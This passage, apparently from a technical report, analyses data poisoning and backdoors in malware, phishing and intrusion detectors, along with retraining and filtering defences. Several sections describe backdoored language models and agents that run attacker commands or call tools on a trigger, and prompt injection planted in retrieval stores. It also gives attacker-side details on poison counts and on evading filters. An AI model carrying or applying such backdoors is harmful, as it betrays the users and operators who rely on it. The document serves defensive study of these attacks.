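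The malware fared worse, with only 47 of the 100 samples behaving maliciously in the sandbox after the trigger was added, down from 93 before any changes. Edits failed mainly because a file was already larger than the trigger allowed. This would limit an attacker trying to protect existing malware, but not one who writes new malware to fit the trigger.

Yang and colleagues then made the attack more realistic. They built triggers from code taken from harmless Android apps and counted the unintended features each piece added. They found suitable code for only 2,171 of the 10,000 features, but the attack still succeeded 92.5% of the time for Mobisec, 79.1% for Leadbolt and 92.0% for Tencentprotect, and MNTD still did little better than guessing. These figures show that a trigger built from realistic code can get past the detector, but they don't measure whether the altered malware still works.

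More recently, *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported effective clean-label backdoors using Windows programs altered in ways meant to preserve their function, again without lowering accuracy on clean data.

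## Poison inherited from pretrained models and retrieved documents

The backdoors in malware classifiers came from files the operator had collected, but many newer detectors also depend on data that somebody else collected. A phishing filter, for example, might start from a language model that another company trained on billions of words from the web. The operator then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on a much smaller set of labelled emails. Even an operator who checks every email in that set will inherit whatever the model learned before.

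Poison can enter such a detector in three places. An outsider can publish poisoned text on the web and wait for a model developer to collect it. A dishonest supplier can put a backdoor in a model and offer it for download. If the detector looks up similar past cases before it reaches a verdict, an attacker can plant false cases in the store it searches. A planted case can take effect as soon as it enters the store, without the detector being retrained.

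The evidence on pretraining data comes from language models that write text or run commands, and the most detailed study of a downloaded model used ordinary image classifiers. The retrieval study, however, tested an intrusion detector.

### A count instead of a share

Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker who needs to poison a fixed share of the text has to write more for a larger model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an earlier study in which poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough for three of four attacks to survive later training. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

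In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a few hundred documents could be enough to poison a language model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the values that a model adjusts during training). The largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. This behaviour is harmless, and they could measure it straight after pretraining.

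The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

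If the same holds for security detectors, a larger training set would no longer protect the malware company in the earlier example, because the risk would depend on the number of poisoned files, 300, rather than their share of the data. Collecting more files from open sources could even increase the risk by giving attackers more chances to add poisoned ones. A cap on how many files each uploader can contribute still helps, because it lowers the number of poisoned files.

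If the result from Souly and colleagues also held for malware classifiers, the argument that poisoning 1% of a commercial malware dataset would take at least 100,000 files would also be less reassuring. But they did not test malware classifiers, and a decision tree may respond to extra clean data quite differently from a language model.

Placing a few hundred documents on the web is not hard. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a cost of about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million captioned images in that public collection.

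### Why extra clean data may not dilute the poison

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a partial explanation based on a model simple enough to solve exactly. The attacker poisons a share π of one class and uses a trigger of strength α, which is how far the trigger shifts an input. To keep the same success rate as π shrinks, the attacker needs

α ∝ π^(−1/2) for a linear classifier, and

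α ∝ π^(−1/4) for a neuron that can learn the trigger as a feature.

If the number of poisoned samples stays fixed while the dataset grows 20-fold, the linear classifier needs a trigger about 4.5 times as strong, but the neuron needs one only about 2.1 times as strong. This helps explain the finding of a near-constant count of poisoned samples, but doesn't predict it exactly, because the trigger still has to grow a little. In both cases, the loss of accuracy on clean inputs is at most proportional to π², which is negligible when π is small.

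Clean data can strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label 7. The patch made the classifier read other digits as 7 9.8% of the time. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%.

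This is probably because, before the clean images were added, the classifier could use the digits' shapes to predict the label 7. The clean images ruled that out, so only the patch could explain the label. An operator who trains a test model on a suspicious batch alone could therefore miss a backdoor that the batch could create when used with the full training set. In their language model tests, Clarke and colleagues found that the attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, regardless of the amount of clean data.

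### The number depends on the behaviour

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) used 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model to test a backdoor that makes an AI agent call a software tool without being asked. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when poison made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The count again mattered more than the share, but the threshold was several times higher than 250. Clean data helped the attacker by keeping the backdoor hidden. When there was at least as much clean data as poison, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

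Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a product. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) carried out such a test on agents that run commands on a user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, roughly 500,000 short documents, and used only clean data in the later training. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in other text, it did so on 10.5% of prompts.

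With only 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, success fell to 1.4% in a single run. A run with 20 times as many documents did slightly worse, at 0.8%, so the exact figures mean little. The low success rate is also weaker evidence against a near-constant count than it seems, because the documents were only about 200 tokens each. All 2,500 together contained about as much text as the 250 documents in the 2025 study. Hu and colleagues also kept the corpus at one size, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the corpus.

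Later training sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning about 90 examples, 2% of those that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then deactivated it. Hu and colleagues used preferences from the same public collection, but their backdoor barely weakened, from 92.0% to 91.3%. A plausible reason is that the preferences concern harmful requests, which the first backdoor exploited, and have little to do with running commands, which the second involved. An operator who fine-tunes a phishing filter on clean emails can't assume that this will remove a backdoor whose trigger never appears in them.

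### A backdoor that waits for the model to be adapted

A model supplier has far more control than someone who posts text on the web, because the supplier chooses all the training data and can test the model before releasing it. The supplier may release only an adapter, a small file that specialises a larger model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that 23 poisoned examples, 4.2% of an adapter's training set, gave the backdoor a success rate above 90%. The rate was about 50% with 19 examples and barely distinguishable from chance with 15. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed essentially constant, as did the detection rate for prompt injections (hidden instructions meant to hijack a language model), so the usual tests would have missed the backdoor. This result is closer to security detection than the results on gibberish or agents.

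In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that the victim unknowingly activates through visual prompt learning, a way to adapt an image classifier with little compute. The victim leaves the downloaded model unchanged and learns a border of pixels that makes the model perform a new task when placed around each image. The attacker, who supplies the model, imitates this step in advance on similar data, then trains the model to give a chosen answer when an image has both a learned border and the trigger.

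On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the attack on a ResNet50 model succeeded 98.66% of the time after adaptation. Before adaptation, the poisoned model put 0.10% of triggered images in the attacker's class, the same as a clean model. The figures for dormancy are not entirely consistent, though. The poisoned model misclassified 24.16% of triggered images, exactly the same as the clean one, but about 28% of ordinary images, compared with 24% for the clean one.

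The researchers tried six defences. They ran the first three in the table on six adapted models, covering three architectures and two versions of the attack. They applied the last three to the downloaded models before adapting those models.

| Defence | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detect a backdoor | Rated all six models clean |
| ABS | Detect a backdoor | Rated all six models clean |
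| MNTD | Detect a backdoor | Between 98% and 100% of its classifiers flagged the two BiT-M-RN50 models, but only 2% to 40% flagged the four ResNet models |
| NAD | Remove a backdoor | The attack on ResNet50 still succeeded 99.10% of the time |
| CLP | Remove a backdoor | Stopped the attack on ResNet18, but accuracy on the new task fell from 77.52% to 52.10% |
| D-BR | Remove a backdoor | Did not stop the attack on ResNet18, and accuracy fell to 13.94% |

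Yang, Wen and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the backdoor being dormant, and Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* repeats the claim. This explanation doesn't fit the three detection methods, which examined models that already had a learned border. Scanning again after adaptation is therefore not a reliable solution.

The verdict on CLP also seems too harsh. In the main experiments, a clean ResNet18 reached only 54.10% on the new task, so CLP left the poisoned model about as accurate as a clean one. The poisoned model was more accurate before the defence because the attacker had trained it on images from the victim's task. That extra accuracy could lead a victim who compares several downloads to choose the poisoned model.

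The attack has practical limits. The supplier has to know roughly what the victim will use the model for, and the victim has to follow the supplier's scheme for matching old labels to new ones. When the researchers prepared the attack with pictures of faces, the trigger worked 79.26% of the time, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 11.50%, which is hardly better than guessing and which any victim would notice. Help Net Security reports that security researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems. Some malware detectors turn a file's bytes into an image, so a similar backdoor could conceivably affect them, but these tests covered only photographs, house numbers and satellite images.

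### False records in an intrusion detector's store

A detector that uses retrieval compares new activity with labelled past cases. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for network traffic. The system turns each connection into a short text, finds the five most similar records in a store of 2,000, and gives them to a language model, which decides whether the connection is harmless or belongs to one of nine types of attack.

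They poisoned the store by adding copies of real attack records with the label changed to "benign". The rest of the text stays the same, so a copy ranks high whenever similar attack traffic arrives, and the language model then receives a record that labels such traffic benign.

The proposed defence gives each retrieved record a suspicion score and moves suspicious records down the ranking. Its most important part compares the record's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its text, with the average embedding of each class. If another class is closer than the one on the label, the record receives a penalty:

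penalty = (d_label − d_nearest) / d_label

Here d_label is the distance to the average of the labelled class and d_nearest is the distance to the closest class average. A relabelled attack should still lie near other attacks of its type, so it should receive a large penalty.

The table gives the F1 score averaged over the ten classes, for 499 test connections and three repetitions. "Recovery", the paper's own measure, is the defended score divided by the score of the clean, undefended system.

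| Planted records | F1 without defence | F1 with defence | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.270 | 0.274 | – |
| 20 (1% of the store's size) | 0.265 | 0.270 | 1.00 |
| 100 (5%) | 0.242 | 0.241 | 0.89 |
| 200 (10%) | 0.225 | 0.216 | 0.80 |
| 400 (20%) | 0.201 | 0.186 | 0.69 |
| 600 (30%) | 0.167 | 0.154 | 0.57 |

With 600 planted records, the undefended system scores 0.62 on the recovery measure, so a score of 0.57 with the defence doesn't show that it repaired more than half of the damage. The defence made no real difference at 5% and did slight harm from 10% upwards. Apurba and colleagues acknowledge the lower scores and suggest that reordering the records pushes out useful clean ones. This is plausible, because a genuine record also receives a penalty if its class overlaps with another.

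The detector was also weak before anyone attacked it. XGBoost, a conventional decision-tree method, scored 0.678 on the same connections. In a separate test with 200 connections, the five retrieved records included at least one of the right class only 19% of the time, compared with about 41% for five records chosen at random. Poisoning might do more damage to a system whose retrieval works, because its verdicts would depend more on the records. The F1 score also combines all kinds of error, so it doesn't show how many attacks the detector classified as harmless.

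One or two planted records changed nothing in these tests. But the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites PoisonedRAG, an attack on general question-answering systems that succeeded over 90% of the time with five documents per target question. Those documents targeted particular questions, while the test with one or two records measured the average effect on 499 connections. An intruder who plants several copies of the traffic they intend to send might be much more successful, especially since the detector reads only five records at a time.

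Apurba and colleagues calculated the defence's class averages from a clean store, which an operator may not have, and they did not test an attacker who writes records close to the benign average. The defence also can't help when the detector retrieves only one record, because there is no other record to move above it. In that setting, instructions hidden in the record changed the verdict in 35% to 55% of cases, compared with at most 2.4% when four clean records accompanied it.

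## Choosing how to retrain when the data may be poisoned

Retraining a detector on outside feeds gives attackers a chance to poison it, as Utomo and colleagues point out. An operator could keep new poison out by never retraining the detector, but its training data would gradually stop resembling the files it has to judge, because software and malware keep changing. Researchers call this change concept drift.

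### What a detector loses when it stops learning

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, used about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 to measure how much performance detectors lose without retraining. They trained four detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The detector that started out best, an ensemble of decision trees, had an F1 score of 97.5% on apps from those two years, 59.5% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47.2% on apps from 2018 to 2025. The share of malware it missed rose from under 2% to 50.5% and then 64.1%. Its false positive rate fell slightly over the same period, so users would have had no extra false alarms to report.

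Yearly results varied widely around these averages, and the detectors did better on apps from 2019 to 2022 than on those from 2018. On an older collection of Android apps, the score for the same type of detector fell from 86.0% to 66.8% and then held steady.

Windows malware detectors also do worse on newer files. *EXE-Bench* (2026) compares 30 of them, all trained on files from 2017 or earlier. The best, which uses decision trees and the EMBER features, had an F1 score of 0.99 on files from that period and averaged 0.78 on files from 2019 to 2022. MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, fell from 0.99 to 0.52. Time may not explain the whole drop, because the later files came from a different collection and the researchers dated them by timestamps that malware authors can forge.

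Retraining recovers part of the performance that detectors lose over time. In *REPLICANT* (2026), seven Android detectors had an average F1 score of 80.4% in their first month. A summary measure of their F1 scores over three years was 26.7% without retraining and 49.8% with monthly updates on 400 selected apps. The size of such losses depends partly on how researchers define malware. When an app needed four antivirus detections instead of two to be labelled malware, the share of 2022 malware that the detectors misclassified fell from 63.8% to 46.9%.

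Over a few months, the loss from not retraining is much smaller. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) used BODMAS, a dataset of Windows files mostly from 2019 and 2020. In the last two months of the dataset, a frozen detector caught 96.2% of the malware and one retrained every month caught 99.5%. The difference is only 3.3 points, but the frozen detector missed more than seven times as much malware. Joyce and colleagues found that their detectors still separated malware from harmless files well when the files first appeared one to 12 weeks after the training data ended.

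*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) reports that a frozen detector built on a language model showed no steady decline over nine months of BODMAS. However, all the files are years older than the language model, so its pretraining data may have included them or reports about them.

An operator who suspects poisoning can therefore probably skip retraining, or go back to an earlier model, for a few weeks without much harm, but doing without new data for years isn't realistic.

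### Why slow poisoning looks like drift

*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists four kinds of drift: sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring. A patient attacker can imitate the slower kinds. Suppose a popular developer tool starts leaving an unusual combination of features in the programs it builds. Over several months, more and more harmless files have that combination, and the detector should learn that it is normally harmless. An attacker who uploads harmless files with a backdoor trigger produces the same trend in the training data. The two cases differ in who made the files and in what malware will later carry the combination, but that malware hasn't appeared yet.

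Legitimate changes in software can look very suspicious to a malware detector. Canale left all the harmless programs built with one common set of developer tools out of the training data. MalConv then gave 18% of those programs a malware score above 0.999, although a decision-tree detector performed far better. If an operator looked for backdoors by running new "harmless" files through last month's MalConv, they would therefore get a false alarm whenever a new set of developer tools became popular.

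A run of strange files from an unknown uploader is also an ambiguous sign of poisoning, because it may come from a malware developer testing a product. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions of their products to public detection tools.

Automatic tests for drift can also miss slow change. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, studied three tests on batches of 50 malware samples. One compares each batch with the previous one, and another compares successive pairs of batches. Tests like these react to the speed of change rather than the total. If the alarm threshold is 0.1 and an attacker shifts the measurement by 0.05 per batch, the measurement can move by 0.5 in ten batches without an alarm.

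Comparing every batch with a fixed set of old, trusted files would reveal the total change. But genuine drift also adds up, so this check would eventually raise an alarm even without an attack.

### Late labels and the detector's own verdicts

An operator could track the detector's errors instead of changes in the data. That requires true labels, which usually arrive late for malware. Under the *EMBER2024* rule, for example, a file can't count as harmless until at least 30 days have passed.

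A company that doesn't want to wait can train on provisional labels, but new malware that antivirus products don't yet recognise will enter the training set labelled as harmless. The company can correct many of these mistakes if it stores the files and looks up their labels again before each retraining. The corrected labels only improve the detector if the new version trains on those files again.

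Some systems go further and retrain on the detector's own verdicts, known as pseudo-labels. *ADAPT* (2025) does this to follow drift without paying experts to label every new file. But any malware the detector misses then becomes a training example of harmless software, so an attacker who evades the detector can also poison its later training data, even without intending to. The frozen detector that Haque and colleagues tested missed about half the malware two to three years after training, so retraining on its verdicts would have added that half to the training set as harmless.

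An operator who retrains every month starts with far fewer errors, and can also discard verdicts the detector is unsure about. Neither precaution stops an attacker who builds malware that the detector confidently labels benign. *ADAPT* suggests that this kind of learning may tolerate random labelling errors but calls defence against targeted poisoning an open challenge. Random errors are spread over many kinds of file, where correct labels outnumber them, but an attacker can concentrate errors on one malware family with few correctly labelled examples.

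### How often to retrain

Frequent retraining shortens the time that new malware can get past the detector. But it also gives antivirus companies less time to correct their labels, and lets an attacker find out sooner whether a batch of poison has worked. The attack on the sphere detector advances with each retraining, so more frequent retraining speeds it up.

A slower schedule leaves more time to examine the data, but a poisoned version stays in use for longer. If the company retrains every three months, a backdoor that gets in will work for at least three months unless somebody notices. Joyce and colleagues' results suggest that such a schedule might be tolerable for most malware. It would be worse for new families, which their detector was less good at catching.

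A third possibility is to retrain only when a test detects drift. Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared this with never retraining and with retraining on every batch. With all three drift tests they tried, retraining only after drift gave accuracy comparable to retraining on every batch and required far fewer models. This is weak evidence for a working malware detector, though, because the models distinguished between malware families, not between malware and harmless software, and each trained on only 30 samples per family. The researchers also tuned the models on the test samples, and they describe the results as an upper bound.

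They did not include an attacker, who could exploit such a rule in two ways. Small enough changes might never trigger retraining, which would leave the detector out of date. Or the attacker could plant the poison first and then upload many odd files to trigger retraining. A fixed schedule at least stops the attacker from choosing when retraining happens.

### How much history to keep

Suppose a company receives 40,000 files a month and trains on the latest twelve monthly batches, or 480,000 files. An attacker poisons 1% of one batch, which is 400 files. The poison rate in the whole training window is

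1% / 12 ≈ 0.083%

The rate stays at 0.083% for a year, until that batch drops out. If the attacker repeats the effort every month, the rate rises by another 0.083 points each time. It reaches 1% after twelve months and stays there for as long as the attacker continues.

The table compares this window with others. The last row assumes that the company had eleven clean batches before the attack began.

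| Data kept | Poison rate after one poisoned month | When that poison leaves | Poison rate after a year of monthly poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest month | 1% | After 1 month | 1% |
| Latest 3 months | 0.33% | After 3 months | 1% |
| Latest 12 months | 0.083% | After 12 months | 1% |
| Everything | 0.083% | Never, though the rate halves after another year | 0.52% |

A long training window dilutes a short attack but keeps its files in the training data for longer, and a steady attack eventually reaches the same poisoning rate in a window of any fixed length. The advantage of a long window is that an attacker needs more files to reach a given rate quickly. If the company keeps only the latest month of data, the attacker needs 200 files to reach a rate of 0.5% within one month. With a twelve-month window, the attacker needs 2,400 files, or 6% of that month's batch, which a limit on each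 uploader is more likely to stop.

All this assumes that the attack's effect depends on the fraction of the training data that is poisoned, as it does for the sphere detector. If malware classifiers respond mainly to the number of poisoned files, as did the language models that Souly and colleagues tested, the 400 files could be nearly as effective among 480,000 as among 40,000, and the long window would keep them in the training data for a year.

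A short training window follows drift more closely, but it drops old malware that may come back. It also leaves fewer examples of rare families, so a few poisoned files have more influence.

A company could keep verified malware for years but unverified files labelled harmless for only a few months. Most of the integrity attacks described so far work through files with that label, so this would remove the more dangerous data sooner. But nearly all the old files left in the training data would then be malicious, and the detector might learn to recognise a file's age instead of its behaviour.

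### Starting from scratch or updating the old model

A batch that drops out of the training window stops affecting the detector only if each new version starts from scratch. Training from scratch takes more computing, but some detectors need little. *EXE-Bench* trained its best detector on about 600,000 files in four minutes, once the features were ready.

Updating the old model is cheaper for a large neural network, but poison can then outlast the data that contained it. For a detector that is simply an average, we can calculate how long. If each monthly update gives the new batch a weight of 1/12 and shrinks everything older to make room, the weight of a batch after *k* further updates is

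(1/12) × (11/12)^k

After a year of further updates, the poisoned batch still has 35% of its original weight, whereas a twelve-month window would have dropped it. No such formula exists for calculating a batch's remaining influence on a neural network, and the experiments with language models showed that later clean training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor.

Updating can also make a model lose what it learned earlier. *ADAPT* describes this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, as particularly relevant to malware detection. One remedy is to mix some stored samples into each update, but if any of them are poisoned, the model will train on them repeatedly.

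Training from scratch is therefore safer, if the company has the resources for it. It also lets corrected labels take effect, because the new version never trains on the old labels.

### Training on everything or on a selection

*Trident* describes active learning as the main way to counter drift in malware detection. Experts periodically label a selection of new samples, usually those with the least certain predictions, and the detector is retrained on them. This directs the experts' limited time to the samples where it helps most, but an attacker can also try to get their own samples into the small selection.

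Suppose 40 of the month's 40,000 files are poisoned, a rate of 0.1%. Experts label the 400 files about which the detector is least certain, and all 40 poisoned files are among them. Poison now makes up 10% of the new training data, a hundred times its share of the feed. In general, selection multiplies the attacker's share by

(fraction of poisoned files selected) / (fraction of all files selected)

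The final poison rate is lower if the company adds the selection to a large older training set, but the detector will learn about new kinds of file mainly from the selection. The experts' labels would not stop a clean-label backdoor.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, from August 2026, tests attacks on this kind of selection. The defender uses one of two drift detectors, CADE or Transcendent, to rank a month's files from most to least unusual. Analysts inspect the top 500, so the attacker's malware must both fool the classifier and stay out of the top 500.

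CADE uses an autoencoder to place similar files close together and gives each file a score for each class:

|d − m| / (b × m)

Here d is the file's distance from the centre of the class, m is the median distance for that class's training files, and b is a constant. A file counts as unusual if even its lowest score is high. Transcendent calculates the share of a class's training files that are at least as untypical of the class as the new file. Under this method, a file counts as unusual if that share is low for its predicted class, or if the file also resembles another class.

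The researchers used Windows files from BODMAS and Android apps from AndroZoo, and averaged their results over 30 runs. The attacker knew 10% of the original training data, could not change labels, and put the same trigger in harmless files for training and later in malware. The defender retrained both the classifier and the drift detector.

With 100 poisoned Windows files, the attack fooled the classifier alone between 87.1% and 100% of the time, depending on which model the attacker had used to design the trigger. The same triggers fooled an unpoisoned classifier between 95.6% and 100% of the time, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of poisoning. Poisoning made a clearer difference on Android when the trigger could change only 50 features. In that case, 4,000 poisoned apps raised the success rate from about 72% to about 87%.

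When the attacker also had to get past the drift detector, more poison sometimes made the attack less successful. The researchers attribute this to the autoencoder, which has to keep harmless files near the centre of their class while telling them apart. When many poisoned files occupy that space, the autoencoder moves files with the trigger outwards, where they look unusual. In one Windows test with a small autoencoder, raising the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 increased the average distance of triggered malware from the harmless centre from 1.15 to 2.33. With a larger autoencoder, the distance fell slightly, from 0.631 to 0.592. A defender can't rely on this effect, and an attacker who knows about it can use less poison.

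The study covers only one retraining and assumes that every file added to the training set is poisoned, so the attacker never has to compete with genuine files for a place. The number of files inspected was also generous, at 500, or 8% of the month's Windows files. A company that collects 500,000 files in three months would have to inspect about 13,400 a month to match that share.

### Checking a continuous feed automatically

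A company that trains on everything it collects needs an automatic check on its incoming data. In May 2026, Dolejš and colleagues simulated a pipeline that relied on agreement among three checking models. They used 40% of their data for the detector's original training set, 20% for the incoming data, 20% for the three checking models together and 20% for the final test.

Without the check, the attacker did more damage with small changes to the malware than with large ones.

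| Changes to the malware | Poison rate | Malware caught after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0% | 94.7% |
| Lightest | 2.85% | 86.0% |
| Heaviest | 6.73% | 93.1% |

The checking models stopped up to 95.6% of the poison, but that figure is for the heaviest changes, which did much less harm than the lightest. The model that examined the structure of each file caught 94.2% by itself, while the other two caught 25.0% and 18.4%. An attacker who found a way to leave the structure almost unchanged might therefore get much more poison through.

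Even a filter that always stops 95.6% leaves a patient attacker with a manageable task. If each poisoned file has an independent 4.4% chance of passing, the number of submissions needed to land 100 files is on average

100 / 0.044 ≈ 2,270

Over a year, that is about six files a day. The filter makes the attack about 23 times as much work, which might deter an attacker who builds each file by hand but not one with a tool that generates variants automatically.

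The files probably wouldn't pass independently, though. Close variants of one program tend to get the same verdict, so an attacker who finds one that passes could submit many more like it. Limiting the number of near-copies and the number of files from each uploader would help against this.

The company can also reduce the damage from files that get through by setting the alarm threshold with verified files that the attacker can't influence, so that mislabelled malware isn't used to set it.

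The check makes it harder for the detector to keep up with drift. It held back 15.5% of the clean files, and these probably included a large share of unfamiliar software, since models trained on older files are most likely to disagree about something new. Unless someone reviews those files, the detector will fall behind on the programs it most needs to learn about. The checking models will go out of date too, and if they retrain only on files they have accepted, any poison they let through will affect which files they accept next.

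## Filtering suspicious data before training

Sanitisation means removing suspicious samples before training. Every rule for deciding which samples are suspicious assumes some difference between poisoned and ordinary data. An attacker who knows that assumption can try to craft poisoned samples that lack this difference.

### What even a good filter leaves behind

Suppose a company collects 1,000,000 samples, 1,000 of them poisoned, and its filter removes 90% of the poison and 1% of the clean data.

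| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Discarded | 900 | 9,990 |
| Kept | 100 | 989,010 |

Only about one discarded sample in twelve is poisoned. In general, if π is the poison rate, t the fraction of poison that the filter removes and f the fraction of clean data it removes, then

poisoned share of the discarded samples = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

With 100 poisoned samples instead of 1,000, the poisoned share of the discarded samples falls from 8.3% to 0.9%. The number of discarded samples is also a poor sign of an attack. The filter would discard 10,000 samples with no poison and 10,890 with 1,000 poisoned samples, and a month with slightly more unusual software could account for that difference. Checking all 10,890 at five minutes each would take about 900 hours.

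The effect of the 100 remaining samples depends on the attack. When Souly and colleagues poisoned language models, 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough, so this filter would have stopped an attacker who planted 1,000. But in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, five files per target made detectors miss more than half of the malicious targets, so 100 files would be enough for 20 targets.

### Filters that measure distance

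The simplest filters calculate the average of each class and discard the samples furthest from it. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, study two versions. The sphere filter keeps a sample x with label y if

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

where μ_y is the mean of the samples with that label. The slab filter looks only at the direction that runs from one class mean to the other:

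|(x − μ_y) · (μ_y − μ_other)| ≤ s_y

The operator can set the limits r_y and s_y so that the filter discards a fixed share of the data. The slab filter can catch a mislabelled sample that lies at an ordinary distance from its class mean but in the direction of the opposite class.

Both filters assume that harmful samples lie far from the mean. This is doubtful for harmless software, which includes programs as different as games, printer drivers and accounting tools. Their average may resemble none of them, and an unusual driver could easily be further from it than a carefully made poisoned file.

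A nearest-neighbour filter handles such variety better. It measures the distance from each sample to, say, its fifth-nearest neighbour and discards samples for which that distance is large, so it keeps a driver if a few similar drivers are present. This approach assumes that poisoned samples are isolated. An attacker can get round it by submitting six nearly identical files, since each then has five very close neighbours and is less likely to be discarded than a rare genuine program.

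Some filters compare labels instead and discard a sample if most of its neighbours have a different one. This would catch a single piece of altered malware labelled "harmless" among correctly labelled malware, but not a group of near-copies with the same wrong label, because most of each copy's neighbours would be other copies.

Removing near-copies first would weaken this protection. Ordinary hashes cannot find them because changing one byte of a file produces a completely different hash. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* suggests also using fuzzy hashes, which stay similar when files are similar, and comparing the files' structure. The attacker then has to make the copies differ more, which could weaken their combined effect on the detector.

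### Rejecting samples that do harm

In 2008, Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence for the SpamBayes filter called "reject on negative impact", or RONI, which judges a message by its effect on the filter rather than by what it looks like. RONI trains one copy of the filter without the message and another with it, then tests both on a set of labelled emails. If the second copy makes clearly more mistakes, RONI leaves the message out of the training data. It repeats the comparison on several small random samples of mail, because one message can noticeably change a filter trained on a few dozen messages but hardly affects one trained on a million.

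RONI worked against attack emails containing a whole dictionary, which make the filter misclassify all sorts of legitimate mail. It could not identify attack emails aimed at one expected message, because the damage would appear only when that message arrived.

RONI can also miss integrity attacks. If a pseudospam attack is built around an unusual product name, none of the test emails will contain the name, so the planted messages won't change any of the verdicts that RONI checks. A backdoor is even harder to detect because it may need hundreds of files, each of which has almost no effect by itself. An operator could test all the files from one uploader together, but would still need test samples that reveal the harm.

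The method is also expensive. Testing a million samples one at a time takes at least a million extra rounds of training.

### Votes from different periods

Anomaly detectors often have no labels to check, so in 2008 Cretu and colleagues proposed filtering the training data with models trained on different periods. The defender divides the training traffic into time slices, perhaps a few hours each, and trains a small model on each slice. The defender then runs all the small models on every item, discards the items that most of the models flag as abnormal, and trains the final detector on the rest.

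This method works if the attack is brief. If malicious traffic appears in three of 25 slices, up to 22 models are trained without it and can vote against it. If an attacker sends some in every slice, all 25 models learn to accept it.

Voting gives better protection against an attacker who starts with ordinary-looking traffic and changes it gradually. Suppose the traffic moves one unit further from normal in each of 25 slices, and each small model accepts anything within five units of its own slice. Only the last six models accept the traffic in the final slice, and the other 19 reject it.

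But the filter would also reject genuine drift at the same pace. If a company launches a new service during the last three slices, 22 models may vote against its traffic. The operator can approve the service by hand or wait until it appears in most of the slices, but the detector will treat it as abnormal during the wait.

### Looking for a shared pattern

Backdoor-poisoned samples all contain the same trigger, a weakness that a distance filter does not exploit. The spectral signatures method looks for the effect of this shared trigger. It takes one class at a time and represents each sample by a list of numbers, usually the internal activations of a neural network trained on the suspect data. It then subtracts the class average, finds the direction in which the samples vary most, and discards the samples that lie farthest along that direction.

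The method assumes that the poison affects this direction noticeably, and a short calculation shows why small amounts often don't. Suppose a fraction p of the class is poisoned and all the poison lies a distance Δ from the clean mean, in a direction in which clean samples hardly vary. The poison adds a variance of p(1 − p)Δ² in that direction. If the clean samples have a standard deviation of s in their own most variable direction, the poison determines the result only when

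Δ > s / √(p(1 − p))

| Poisoned share of the class | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 s |
| 1% | 10 s |
| 0.1% | 32 s |

When poison makes up only 0.1% of the training data, the method detects it only if it lies extremely far from the clean data. If the poison is closer, the filter scores samples along a direction of ordinary variation and mostly discards clean ones. Checking several directions helps, but each extra direction also flags more clean samples as suspicious.

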